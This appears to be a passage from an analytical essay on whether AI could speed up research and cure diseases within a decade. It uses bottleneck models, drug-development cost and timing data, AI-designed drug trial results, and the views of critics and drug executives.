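A simple formula shows how much of the work AI would have to take over to make a project ten times faster. Suppose that the project consists of steps that must follow one another, and that it takes a time *T*. If AI cuts a share *s* of that time to zero, the rest still takes (1 − *s*)*T*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

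*T* / ((1 − *s*)*T*) = 1 / (1 − *s*)

This is an upper bound, because no real step takes zero time. If the automated steps become *k* times faster, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only parts of it speed up.

If a project has ten steps of one month each and AI does eight of them instantly, the other two still take two months, so the project goes at most 5 times faster. If AI does nine instantly, the project takes one month and goes 10 times faster.

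| Steps automated, out of ten | Each runs 10 times faster | Each runs 100 times faster | Each is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI does eight of ten equally long research steps at ten times human speed, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Raising the AI's speed on those eight steps to a hundred times human speed would make research 4.8 times as fast. Keeping it at ten times and adding a ninth step would make research 5.3 times as fast. Covering more steps therefore soon matters more than getting better at the same ones, which seems to favor general AI.

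Whether general AI has an advantage still depends on which steps are left. Suppose narrow tools already do eight of the ten steps instantly and people do the other two in two months. If both remaining steps consist of thinking, such as choosing what to study and making sense of an unexpected result, general AI could take them over and remove the limit. If one step is thinking and the other is growing tissue, general AI shortens the project from two months to one. If the two steps are growing the tissue and measuring it, the project takes two months with or without general AI. General AI then adds no benefit over the narrow tools, even though a laboratory using it finishes five times faster than it would with the old methods. The same is true when the remaining steps are putting up a building or waiting for a patient's tumor to respond.

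The share *s* is a share of time, not of tasks, which matters a lot in Karnofsky's example. If AI automates 99 percent of research tasks and all tasks take equally long, research can speed up at most a hundredfold. If the remaining 1 percent of tasks take up half of the total research time, it can speed up at most twofold.

The formula also covers only a single pass through a fixed set of steps, and intelligence can reduce the number of passes. If a team usually has to try ten drug candidates in turn, at ten months each, before one works, the search takes 100 months. Automating eight of the ten steps cuts it to 20 months. If the team also learns to pick candidates twice as well, it needs only five attempts and finishes in 10 months, a tenth of the original time. Narrow tools that predict how molecules behave can also improve the choice of candidates, so only part of this gain would depend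 on general AI.

### The Manhattan Project

Mukunda thinks the United States has already tried something like a country of geniuses. During the Second World War it brought physicists such as Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer to Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while about 80 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, that produced uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $74 million for Los Alamos, $1.188 billion for Oak Ridge and $390 million for Hanford.

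If the thinking at Los Alamos had been free, the Manhattan Project would have cost 4 percent less. Applying the bottleneck bound to cost instead of time gives an improvement of 1/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.04 times. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

The small percentage understates what intelligence contributed. Without Los Alamos there would have been no bomb, however much the government spent on uranium. Scientists and engineers elsewhere also did a great deal of thinking to design the plants. Ignorance raised the building costs too. The Oak Ridge total includes $512 million for a plant that separated uranium by gaseous diffusion and $478 million for one that used electromagnets. The project's leaders pursued both methods partly because they could not tell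 in advance which would work. With better foresight they might have saved some of that money, though they would still have needed an enormous plant. The comparison also fits some promises much better than others. A new reactor needs heavy construction, but a biologist with an idea for a new protein can often test it in an ordinary laboratory.

### Latency and throughput

A field of science can speed up by cutting its latency, the time one project takes from start to finish, or by raising its throughput, the number of projects it finishes each year. An institute that starts one ten-year project every January finishes one a year. If it got enough AI researchers, laboratories and money in 2027 to start ten a year, its throughput would eventually rise tenfold, but it would still finish only one project a year through 2036, because the additional ones would not be ready until 2037. If it instead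 cut its latency from ten years to two, it would finish the project it started in 2027 by 2029.

Amodei uses the same distinction to explain why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He writes that experiments and hardware take a certain amount of time, and that researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce by logic, but he thinks "massive parallelism may be possible" as well. He is therefore very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to the idea that it could deliver 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which he admits may sound absurd.

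On this view, meeting the deadline depends on the longest chain of discoveries in which each needs the one before. If each discovery takes two years, Amodei's decade has room for five in a row. A cure that needs twelve would take 24 years, no matter how many AI systems work on it, unless they find a way to skip or shorten a step. Nobody has good measurements of how long these chains are in biology, and that gap matters at least as much to his forecast as how intelligent the systems become.

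For patients, throughput affects how many diseases get a treatment, while latency affects how soon a given treatment arrives. Drug trials, which often take years, account for much of that latency. To raise throughput, a company can copy an AI biologist for the cost of the computing, but each copy that runs its own experiments also needs equipment, materials and often animals.

### A model of research with bottlenecks

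Amodei did not put his idea of marginal returns into equations. An economist at Northwestern University did so in a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, indexed by *j* from 0 to 1, and writes the speed of progress as

*dZ/dt* = ζ *Z*^φ [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ *dj*]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

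Here *Z* measures whatever the research is meant to improve, such as how long people survive a certain cancer, and *r*(*j*) is the amount of work done on task *j*. The constant ζ sets the scale, and the exponent φ describes whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. The most important number is θ, which describes the strength of the bottlenecks. The lower it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the total. At θ = −1, the bracket is a harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, making one of them infinitely productive raises their harmonic mean only from 1 to 2.

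Jones assumes that people can do every task and machines can do some of them. A research team has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given, and divides its money to get the fastest progress. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on labor, so in his main examples the other third goes on machines, a category that covers microscopes and buildings as well as computers. With θ = −1, he gets these results:

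| Change in AI | Progress speeds up by at most |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at half of the tasks machines now do | 1.44 times |
| Infinitely productive at all the tasks machines now do | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over every human task, but are no more productive than now | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive, and takes over 25 percent of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive, and takes over 90 percent of human tasks | 225 times |

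The third row also assumes that machines now do half of all research tasks. In the last two rows, AI makes every machine task infinitely productive, including those that now need a microscope or a particle accelerator.

To speed up research tenfold, AI must take over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers now do, even if it is infinitely good at them. If AI takes over 60 percent, machines have to become about 100 times more productive, and at 80 percent about 10 times is enough. Jones applies this to Amodei's definition. If θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, millions of cheap geniuses will not make progress ten times faster. He expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics. Recent events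 fit his prediction for mathematics. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI said its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, in 88 hours.

The figure of 225 is the square of the speed-up that the bottleneck bound allows. The tasks that people keep in that case took up a fifteenth of the original budget, so the bound alone would allow a speed-up of 15. Jones multiplies this by another 15 because the team can now spend its whole budget on those tasks and hire fifteen times as many people to do them. That makes sense for tasks such as preparing samples or interviewing patients, but hiring more technicians doesn't shorten the wait to see whether a mouse develops a tumor. So in biology, the higher numbers are probably overestimates wherever the remaining tasks consist of waiting.

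In other respects the model may be too pessimistic. Its value of −1 for θ comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated a negative θ in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and about −1 in the median field. But they compared teams made up of different people, so nobody knows whether the same value holds when AI takes over part of the work. The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas Amodei expects AI to invent methods that make some slow tasks unnecessary.

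Jones supports the low value with an example from his own field. Solving the equations for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime. His computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. He thinks AlphaFold has had a similarly limited effect on drug design as a whole. He also suspects bottlenecks occur at several levels. The body depends on many organs, so a cure for heart disease would extend lifespan much less if cancer and dementia remain.

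A 2.25-fold speed-up would produce roughly 22 years of progress in ten years. That is less than half the low end of Amodei's forecast, but it would still be an extraordinary decade for medicine.

### A model in which returns level off

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. Intelligence tasks are those that someone could do remotely. Physical tasks need a body or a machine on the spot, so surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. Total output *Y* depends on physical output *P* and intelligence output *I*:

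*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ sets the importance of the physical part, and ρ describes how easily one part can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu assume that the two complement each other, as a recipe and a cook do, which makes ρ negative. As *I* grows without limit while *P* stays fixed, the second term approaches zero and *Y* approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × *P*. They call this intelligence saturation.

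Their main scenario uses a τ of 0.2 and a ρ of about −0.67. Suppose *P* and *I* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. Ten times as much intelligence then raises output to about 4.4, a hundred times as much to 8.7, and a thousand times as much to 10.5. Infinite intelligence gives 11.2. The later gains are tiny compared with the added intelligence, but output still grows about elevenfold, so returns that level off are compatible with very large benefits.

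The height of the ceiling is also little more than a guess. Kording and Marinescu chose their value of τ for illustration. If it were 0.35, the ceiling would be 4.8, and if it were 0.1, the ceiling would be about 32. They also have no direct measurement of ρ, so they use a value from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. If ρ were above zero, there would be no ceiling at all. Their model explains why returns to intelligence could level off, but it can't be used to predict when that would happen in biology.

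Growth in *P* would raise the ceiling, for example if robots became cheap enough to staff thousands of laboratories. Kording and Marinescu expect *P* to grow slowly. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months.

They point to information technology as historical evidence. Computers improved exponentially for decades, but at the height of their effect, in the 1990s and 2000s, they added no more than one percentage point to annual economic growth. Their evidence about individuals is less convincing. It comes from the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140, who did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes. The study had also turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were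 too low. Differences among clever children reveal very little about a system that outperforms every human scientist.

### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

In these economic models, a shortage of other inputs limits what extra intelligence can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring AI's abilities, has suggested a more basic limit. In March 2026 posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value, and that people are wrong to imagine it as a quantity like height, which can increase forever. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder. At some point the ball is so close to a perfect sphere that further work barely changes it. He thinks the smartest people are close to the limit but not quite at it. Machines will also have greater speed and perfect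 memory, but he says people can get most of those advantages from ordinary computers and other tools.

Chollet offered this as a conjecture, and no one has measured where the limit lies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a version that is easier to test. They argue that many important outcomes depend so much on chance that trained people already predict them about as well as possible, and they expect that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than those people do. Success or failure at forecasting elections would be weak evidence about chemistry, where chance matters much less and a laboratory can repeat an experiment.

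Smith accepts that Chollet may be right and still expects large gains. Companies can copy AI as fast as they can build data centers, so the world could have far more intelligence even if no single system were much cleverer than a person. AI could also gather practical know-how that no individual has. The German company Zeiss makes extremely precise mirrors using many small tricks spread among its employees, and Smith thinks AI connected to cameras and sensors could learn such tricks and improve on them quickly. His most speculative idea is that nature may follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. One example he gives is human language, which language models handle well although researchers never managed to reduce it to simple rules.

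If Smith is right about cloud laws, scientists could make great progress with machines that reason no better than a good biologist. Those machines would not necessarily have to be general. AlphaFold, a narrow tool, already uses patterns in a huge body of protein data without giving biologists a simple law of folding.

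## Curing disease

Drug companies record how long each step of their work takes, what it costs and how often it fails, so medicine is a good place to test how much extra intelligence would help. Most of the cures Amodei predicts would have to reach patients as drugs, vaccines or gene therapies, which all go through broadly the same steps.

### The path of a drug

Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein they believe plays a part in a disease. They screen large numbers of molecules until they find a "hit" that acts on the target. Chemists then alter the hit to make it stronger and more selective, until it is good enough to test in animals for toxic effects. Trials in people follow in three phases. Phase I is mainly a safety check in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, often in one or two hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo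 or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

*How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug maker Eli Lilly, estimates the time and cost of each step in developing a drug. The table's times, costs (in 2008 dollars) and success rates for the steps before human trials come from that paper. The remaining success rates come from the trade association BIO, which counted how many drugs passed each phase between 2011 and 2020.

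| Stage | Years | Cost per candidate | Share that goes on | Candidates needed for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hit | 1.0 | $1 million | 80% | 36 |
| Turning the hit into a lead | 1.5 | $2.5 million | 75% | 29 |
| Improving the lead | 2.0 | $10 million | 85% | 22 |
| Animal tests | 1.0 | $5 million | 69% | 18 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | $15 million | 52% | 13 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | $40 million | 29% | 6.6 |
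| Phase III | 2.5 | $150 million | 58% | 1.9 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | 1.1 |

On these figures, one approved drug takes 13.5 years and costs about $1.2 billion, including spending on drugs that fail. Trials and review account for roughly two-thirds of the cost. The consulting firm Deloitte, which counts differently, put the average for large companies at about $2.2 billion in 2024. NDTV gives 10 to 12 years for the whole process. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay on regulation, gives 7 to 8 years for the regulatory part alone, which fits the last four rows of the table. BIO found a longer time, 10.5 years, from the start of Phase I to approval.

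The table leaves out the search for the drug's target, which can take decades of basic research. It also counts approvals, and few approved drugs are cures. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risks, told IEEE Spectrum (*Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?*, 2026) that medicine has yet to cure any complex chronic disease. It manages diabetes and heart disease well, and she hopes for the same with cancer.

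### Faster discovery or fewer failures

AI could improve this process by finding candidates sooner or by finding candidates that fail less often. Newmoney's *Novartis* reports round figures that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug maker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, gave the Financial Times in November 2026. He said that the work before human trials takes four years on average, the whole process takes 12, and 8 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed. To compare the two improvements, suppose that companies start human trials of 100 new drugs every year. At that success rate, the trials yield 8 approvals a year.

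Suppose that from January 2027 AI cuts discovery from four years to zero. Patients then wait 8 years for a new drug instead of 12, but companies can still afford only 100 trials a year and still get 8 approvals. If AI instead doubles the success rate to 16 percent, the wait remains 12 years but approvals rise to 16 a year. The increase starts in 2035, when the better candidates that enter trials in 2027 finish them.

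| Change from January 2027 | Wait for a new drug | Approvals a year | Total approvals, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 8 | 80 |
| Discovery takes no time | 8 years | 8 | 80 |
| Success rate doubles | 12 years | 8, then 16 from 2035 | 96 |
| Both | 8 years | 8, then 16 from 2035 | 96 |

Doubling the success rate therefore produces more new drugs, while instant discovery shortens the wait. If discovery also became free, companies could spend the savings on trials. By the costs in the stage table, they could then run about 50% more trials, which would raise approvals to 12 a year, still fewer than the 16 from doubling the success rate.

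Neither improvement gets a drug conceived in 2027 to patients before 2035. Amodei's deadline for ending cancer and Alzheimer's is 2036, so the trials themselves would have to be much shorter to meet it.

The easiest place to double the success rate would be Phase II, where 71 percent of drugs fail. The overall rate would double if drugs passed Phase II as often as they now pass Phase III. Part of the problem is safety. Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* reports that Alex Devereson, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, attributes around a quarter of mid- and late-stage failures to "off-target" effects, meaning unintended effects in the body. If AI could predict all of these effects, chemists could design around them, and every drug rescued this way passed its trial, the overall rate would rise from 8 to about 15 percent. Current models predict such effects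 badly, but the task is narrow, and a specialized system with enough data on side effects might do it as well as a general one.

Narasimhan expects less. He thinks AI could cut the average wait for a drug from 12 years to 8 within the next decade, and he hopes it will raise the success rate from 8 to 12 percent. That would mean 50 percent more drugs, each arriving four years sooner, which would be one of the largest improvements in the industry's history. He offered these estimates as a reason not to expect a cure for cancer in 5 to 10 years.

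### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, is a narrow AI system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what other molecules it can stick to. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and compares it with related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from about 170,000 known structures. It then predicts the position of every atom and scores how reliable each part of the prediction is.

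According to an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, working out a handful of difficult protein structures could take up most of a doctoral student's twenties before AlphaFold. A structural biologist quoted in the article said that when Google DeepMind released predictions for the proteins of the human body in July 2021, everything he had been working on seemed to be "just … done". A predicted structure can save drug makers months or years when nobody has measured the structure of the protein they want to target. It saves much less when they already have a measured structure, as they do for many popular targets.

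The gain falls within the first three stages of the table, which together take 4.5 of the 13.5 years. Even if tools like AlphaFold cut those stages to zero, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. Transformer also points out scientists could know the shape of every protein and still not be much closer to understanding how a tumor spreads.

AlphaFold also had unusual advantages. Generations of biologists had put the protein structures they measured into one standardized collection, the Protein Data Bank. The answer was always a shape, which laboratories could check. No comparable collection exists for cancer, where the answer might be a small molecule, a living cell or a change in when doctors start treatment. AlphaFold's success therefore shows how well a narrow system can do once people have gathered the right data, but it is little evidence of what any system could do without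 such data.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One program ranked genes by how likely they were to drive the disease and selected the protein TNIK. Another generated molecules to block it, which chemists then made and tested. Both programs were narrow.

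Insilico published the phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the lowest dose as on the placebo and somewhat more common on the other two. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the 17 on placebo.

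This result is small, though ProMarket calls it the brightest so far. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 11 to 186 milliliters for the treated group and from −116 to 76 for the placebo group. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. A larger, longer trial will have to settle that, and half or more of the drugs that look promising at this stage later fail.

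Recursion, another prominent AI drug company, also uses software for a narrow task, comparing images of diseased and treated cells. The software suggested a known compound as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. An early sign of benefit did not last over a longer period, and the company dropped the program in 2025. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the decision to shelve several drugs was "data-driven" and a planned result of Recursion's merger with a competitor.

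A few candidates have reached Phase III trials. Generate Biomedicines is testing an antibody for severe asthma. In December 2025, Takeda reported success with zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. People disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, since its design relied heavily on conventional physics. According to Rawat, the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drug by November 2026. The first approval may be close, but a new treatment for psoriasis, which doctors can already treat with several good drugs, would be little evidence about whether AI can help cure cancer.

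Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, attracts the most money. It raised $5 billion in November 2026. Its design software is also narrow, since it predicts how a drug molecule sits in a protein. Dubach, a blogger who follows the field, reports that the software gets 50 percent of a set of difficult predictions right, compared with 23 percent for AlphaFold 3, the newest public version of AlphaFold. In January 2026 Hassabis, who also heads Isomorphic, expected the company's first trials in people by the end of the year.

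Isomorphic's customers pay mainly for results. Eli Lilly paid it $45 million at the start of their partnership and promised up to $1.7 billion more if drugs reach agreed milestones. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion more on similar terms. Together, the two companies promised up to about $35 for every dollar they paid upfront. Drug makers often write contracts like this, with or without AI, because many promising molecules fail.

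*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, published by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, provides the best available count of trial results for these drugs. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88 percent) had passed Phase I, compared with an average of 52 percent reported by BIO, a biotechnology trade group. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had passed. That is slightly above the usual 29 percent, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

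If AI-discovered drugs kept their advantage in Phase I and did only as well as others afterwards, about 13 percent of them would reach patients, compared with 8 percent now. ProMarket has a plausible explanation for the pattern. A drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the idea about the disease is wrong. AI has become good at avoiding bad molecules, which tend to fail early and cheaply. It has done much less about mistaken ideas, which tend to cause failures in Phase II and III, after companies have spent far more.

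### Claude's enzyme and Anthropic's drug program

All of these results came from narrow systems. The most prominent claim for a general system concerns the molecular machine that Amodei announced in September 2026. Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI Really Make a Scientific Discovery on Its Own?*, then reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

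If so, the result came from both a general model and human specialists, who had already done much of the work. Claude's share depends on how much it added to what the group had told it. Its contribution was probably to save the group some time, since after four years of work on the system they might well have finished without it. A general model also cannot produce data like the group's four years of unpublished laboratory work just by thinking.

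Even a new gene-editing mechanism that was entirely Claude's work would be a long way from a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, but regulators did not approve the first therapy that uses it, for inherited blood disorders, until late 2023.

Anthropic's drug program, which combines general models with laboratories and human staff, is at an early stage. Besides the one-person company mentioned earlier, Anthropic has bought a biotech firm that had worked in secret. If Anthropic began work on a drug in October 2026, the drug would reach patients in late 2038 by Narasimhan's averages, or in late 2034 if discovery were instant. The program can therefore help meet the 2036 deadline only if Claude greatly shortens discovery and the first candidates happen to succeed.

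### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the bottleneck

Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (March 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the promise to cure cancer. She argues that a lack of data, the complexity of biology and bad incentives hold back new treatments more than a lack of intelligence does. She draws on her experience of running trials and founding medical companies, and on her father's death from esophageal cancer. Five-year survival for that disease was 20 percent when he fell ill in 2011 and is 21.9 percent now.

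Javorsky argues that AI can't learn from measurements nobody has made. Doctors mostly start measuring people once they are ill, and hospitals designed their electronic records for billing. By her figures, up to 70 percent of published biomedical findings also fail when other scientists repeat the experiment, and an AI trained on them would learn the errors along with the facts. Some of the missing data are hard to collect. Transformer gives the example of a tumor that stops responding to a drug. A doctor can take a sample, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells change.

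Complexity makes the shortage worse. A computer can work forward from known rules in chess or physics, but biologists have no such rules for the body. Every cancer is different, and cells differ even within a single tumor. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, McCarty notes that even the bacterium *E. coli*, a far simpler organism, has hundreds of genes whose purpose is unknown, though scientists have studied it more than any other microbe. If a biologist moves a plant gene into it, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein.

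Javorsky's clearest example of bad incentives is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a narrow AI model and tested successfully in mice in 2020. Patients still can't get it. She blames the market, because doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly to stop bacteria from becoming resistant, which leaves little profit for the maker. A more intelligent model could find many more such antibiotics without making them more profitable.

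She is less convincing when she says that medical knowledge has grown rapidly without greatly reducing cancer deaths or increasing the number of new drugs. According to the American Cancer Society, the cancer death rate in the United States fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The FDA approved about 50 new drugs in 2024, roughly twice the yearly average of the 2000s. The growing number of papers is also a poor measure of intelligence, and a system that could read them all and tell which were wrong would be new.

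Some of the other obstacles she describes are also partly problems of intelligence. Inventing a way to measure a living cell without killing it takes cleverness, and so does choosing which data to collect. Her strongest point is that money might do more good elsewhere. She compares the 2025 budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States, with the amount she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The first is $7.2 billion and the second is $540 billion. She told IEEE Spectrum that she is very optimistic about AI in medicine, provided the money goes to "the right types of AI" and to collecting data.

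Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of today's AI, agrees with most of this. In *F Cancer*, he calls Amodei's claims about doubling the human lifespan ridiculous and accepts that market failures can block a good drug. His one objection is that Javorsky plays down how much depends on finding the right algorithm and how far researchers are from having it. He thinks beating cancer will take both reform and "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology.

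Marcus is therefore closer to Amodei than his tone suggests, since both think much better AI would make a large difference. But a system that reasoned only about chemistry and biology could still be narrow, so his objection is a reason to build better AI for science, but not necessarily general AI.

### The drug makers' objections

Drug company executives were blunter when the Wall Street Journal asked them about the promises in November 2026. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology executive telling him that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years. "That's complete BS," he said. Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug. "It just doesn't work by itself," he added, a remark Johnson also quotes in *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*.

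Ordinary drug projects fail nearly as often as these fifty did. By the figures in the stage table, a project that starts with a target has a slightly under 3 percent chance of producing an approved drug, so fifty independent projects would have about a one-in-four chance of producing none. Leiden's experience is evidence against companies' claims that AI can already do the job alone, but it is much weaker evidence about Amodei's virtual biologist, which nobody has built yet.

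The other executives were more polite. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca said that talk of AI curing cancer was "maybe a little bit of a jump". George Yancopoulos, chief scientist at Regeneron, did not believe that AI would cut development from 15 years to five, according to Newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*. Devereson complained that investors fund the easiest problems rather than the most important ones. Investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, more than double the 2023 amount.

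Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, had raised a different objection in March. He said that the large AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry problems (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). Marcus quotes his explanation that developers train them on human language and not on the language of chemistry, physics and biology. This criticism is specific to general models, and it suggests that a drug maker would get more from systems trained on molecules. Lilly has invested accordingly, in Isomorphic and in a joint project with the chip maker Nvidia worth up to $1 billion. General models have improved quickly, though, so a judgment on those of early 2026 may soon be out of date.

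These executives have interests on both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to buy biotech firms and may become competitors, so established companies gain if investors doubt the AI companies. But the executives also buy AI tools and would profit from cheaper research. Bayer used AI to go through 100 million patient records in a few days and choose the five diseases that best suited its gene-editing technology. Narasimhan is the hardest to dismiss as a rival, because he sits on Anthropic's board and so has a duty to want the company to succeed. He told the Financial Times that scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body. Nobody could measure such a percentage, but he reasons that models can learn code and language more easily because people understand far more of how those work. ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* reported that he also expects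 companies will still have to test drugs in animals and then in people.

Failed predictions give the skeptics some support. The cancer doctor Vinay Prasad recalls a promise that by 2015 doctors would use patients' genes to choose their blood pressure pills. Others promised him that CAR-T therapy, one of the breakthroughs on Amodei's list, would have stopped most solid tumors by now. The therapy works against several blood cancers but has no American approval for any solid tumor.

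### Trials of drugs that work well

In his 2024 essay, Amodei responded to the objection that trials take years. He wrote that much of their slowness, though not all, comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge trials to tell the benefit from chance and weigh it against the side effects. Drugs that work very well go through much faster. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If AI designs drugs that plainly work, he expects each to need about a year from start to finish.

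Statistics support him on the size of trials. In a trial of a cancer drug with two equal groups, researchers have to wait for a certain number of deaths before they can draw a conclusion. A standard formula puts this number at about

*D* = 42 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The 42 gives researchers a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for significance. A drug that cuts the death rate by 20 percent (*h* = 0.8) needs about 840 deaths. One that cuts it by half needs about 87. For an aggressive cancer that kills most patients within a year, a drug of that quality could prove itself quickly in a small trial.

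The formula counts deaths but not the time they take to occur, which is long in slow diseases. If researchers tested a perfect Alzheimer's drug on healthy 60-year-olds, few people in either the treated or the control group would fall ill in the first ten years. A much larger trial would gather the early cases sooner, but it would cost much more and could not show that the protection lasts. Rare side effects are also no easier to find when a drug works well. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one person in 1,000.

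Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, thinks Amodei confuses how often trials succeed with how fast they run. She makes this argument in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a response to a later interview in which he repeated the one-year figure. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict the effect in women so well that 84 percent of drugs pass Phase III, against 58 percent for all diseases. Yet better candidates have not made the trials shorter. The trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough bones to break. The expense drove companies away, and only two candidates remain in late-stage trials.

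The COVID vaccines are a strange example for Amodei to choose, because little of their development time was spent on design. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on about January 11, 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Greater intelligence might have helped earlier, since the quick design relied on years of research into related viruses and decades of work on mRNA.

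The Covid-19 vaccine trials were large, even though the vaccines worked extremely well. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in theirs. By the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and only 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. The companies needed so many volunteers because fewer than one in a hundred people on placebo caught the disease during those few months.

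The COVID-19 vaccine trials finished quickly because the virus spread fast and made people ill within days. Javorsky rejects the comparison for this reason, since COVID takes two weeks and chronic diseases take decades. Governments had also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran some trial phases at the same time. This part of the example supports Amodei, since it shows that people can remove a lot of delay when they badly want to. But they did it with money and political will, and could do the same for other urgent diseases without general AI.

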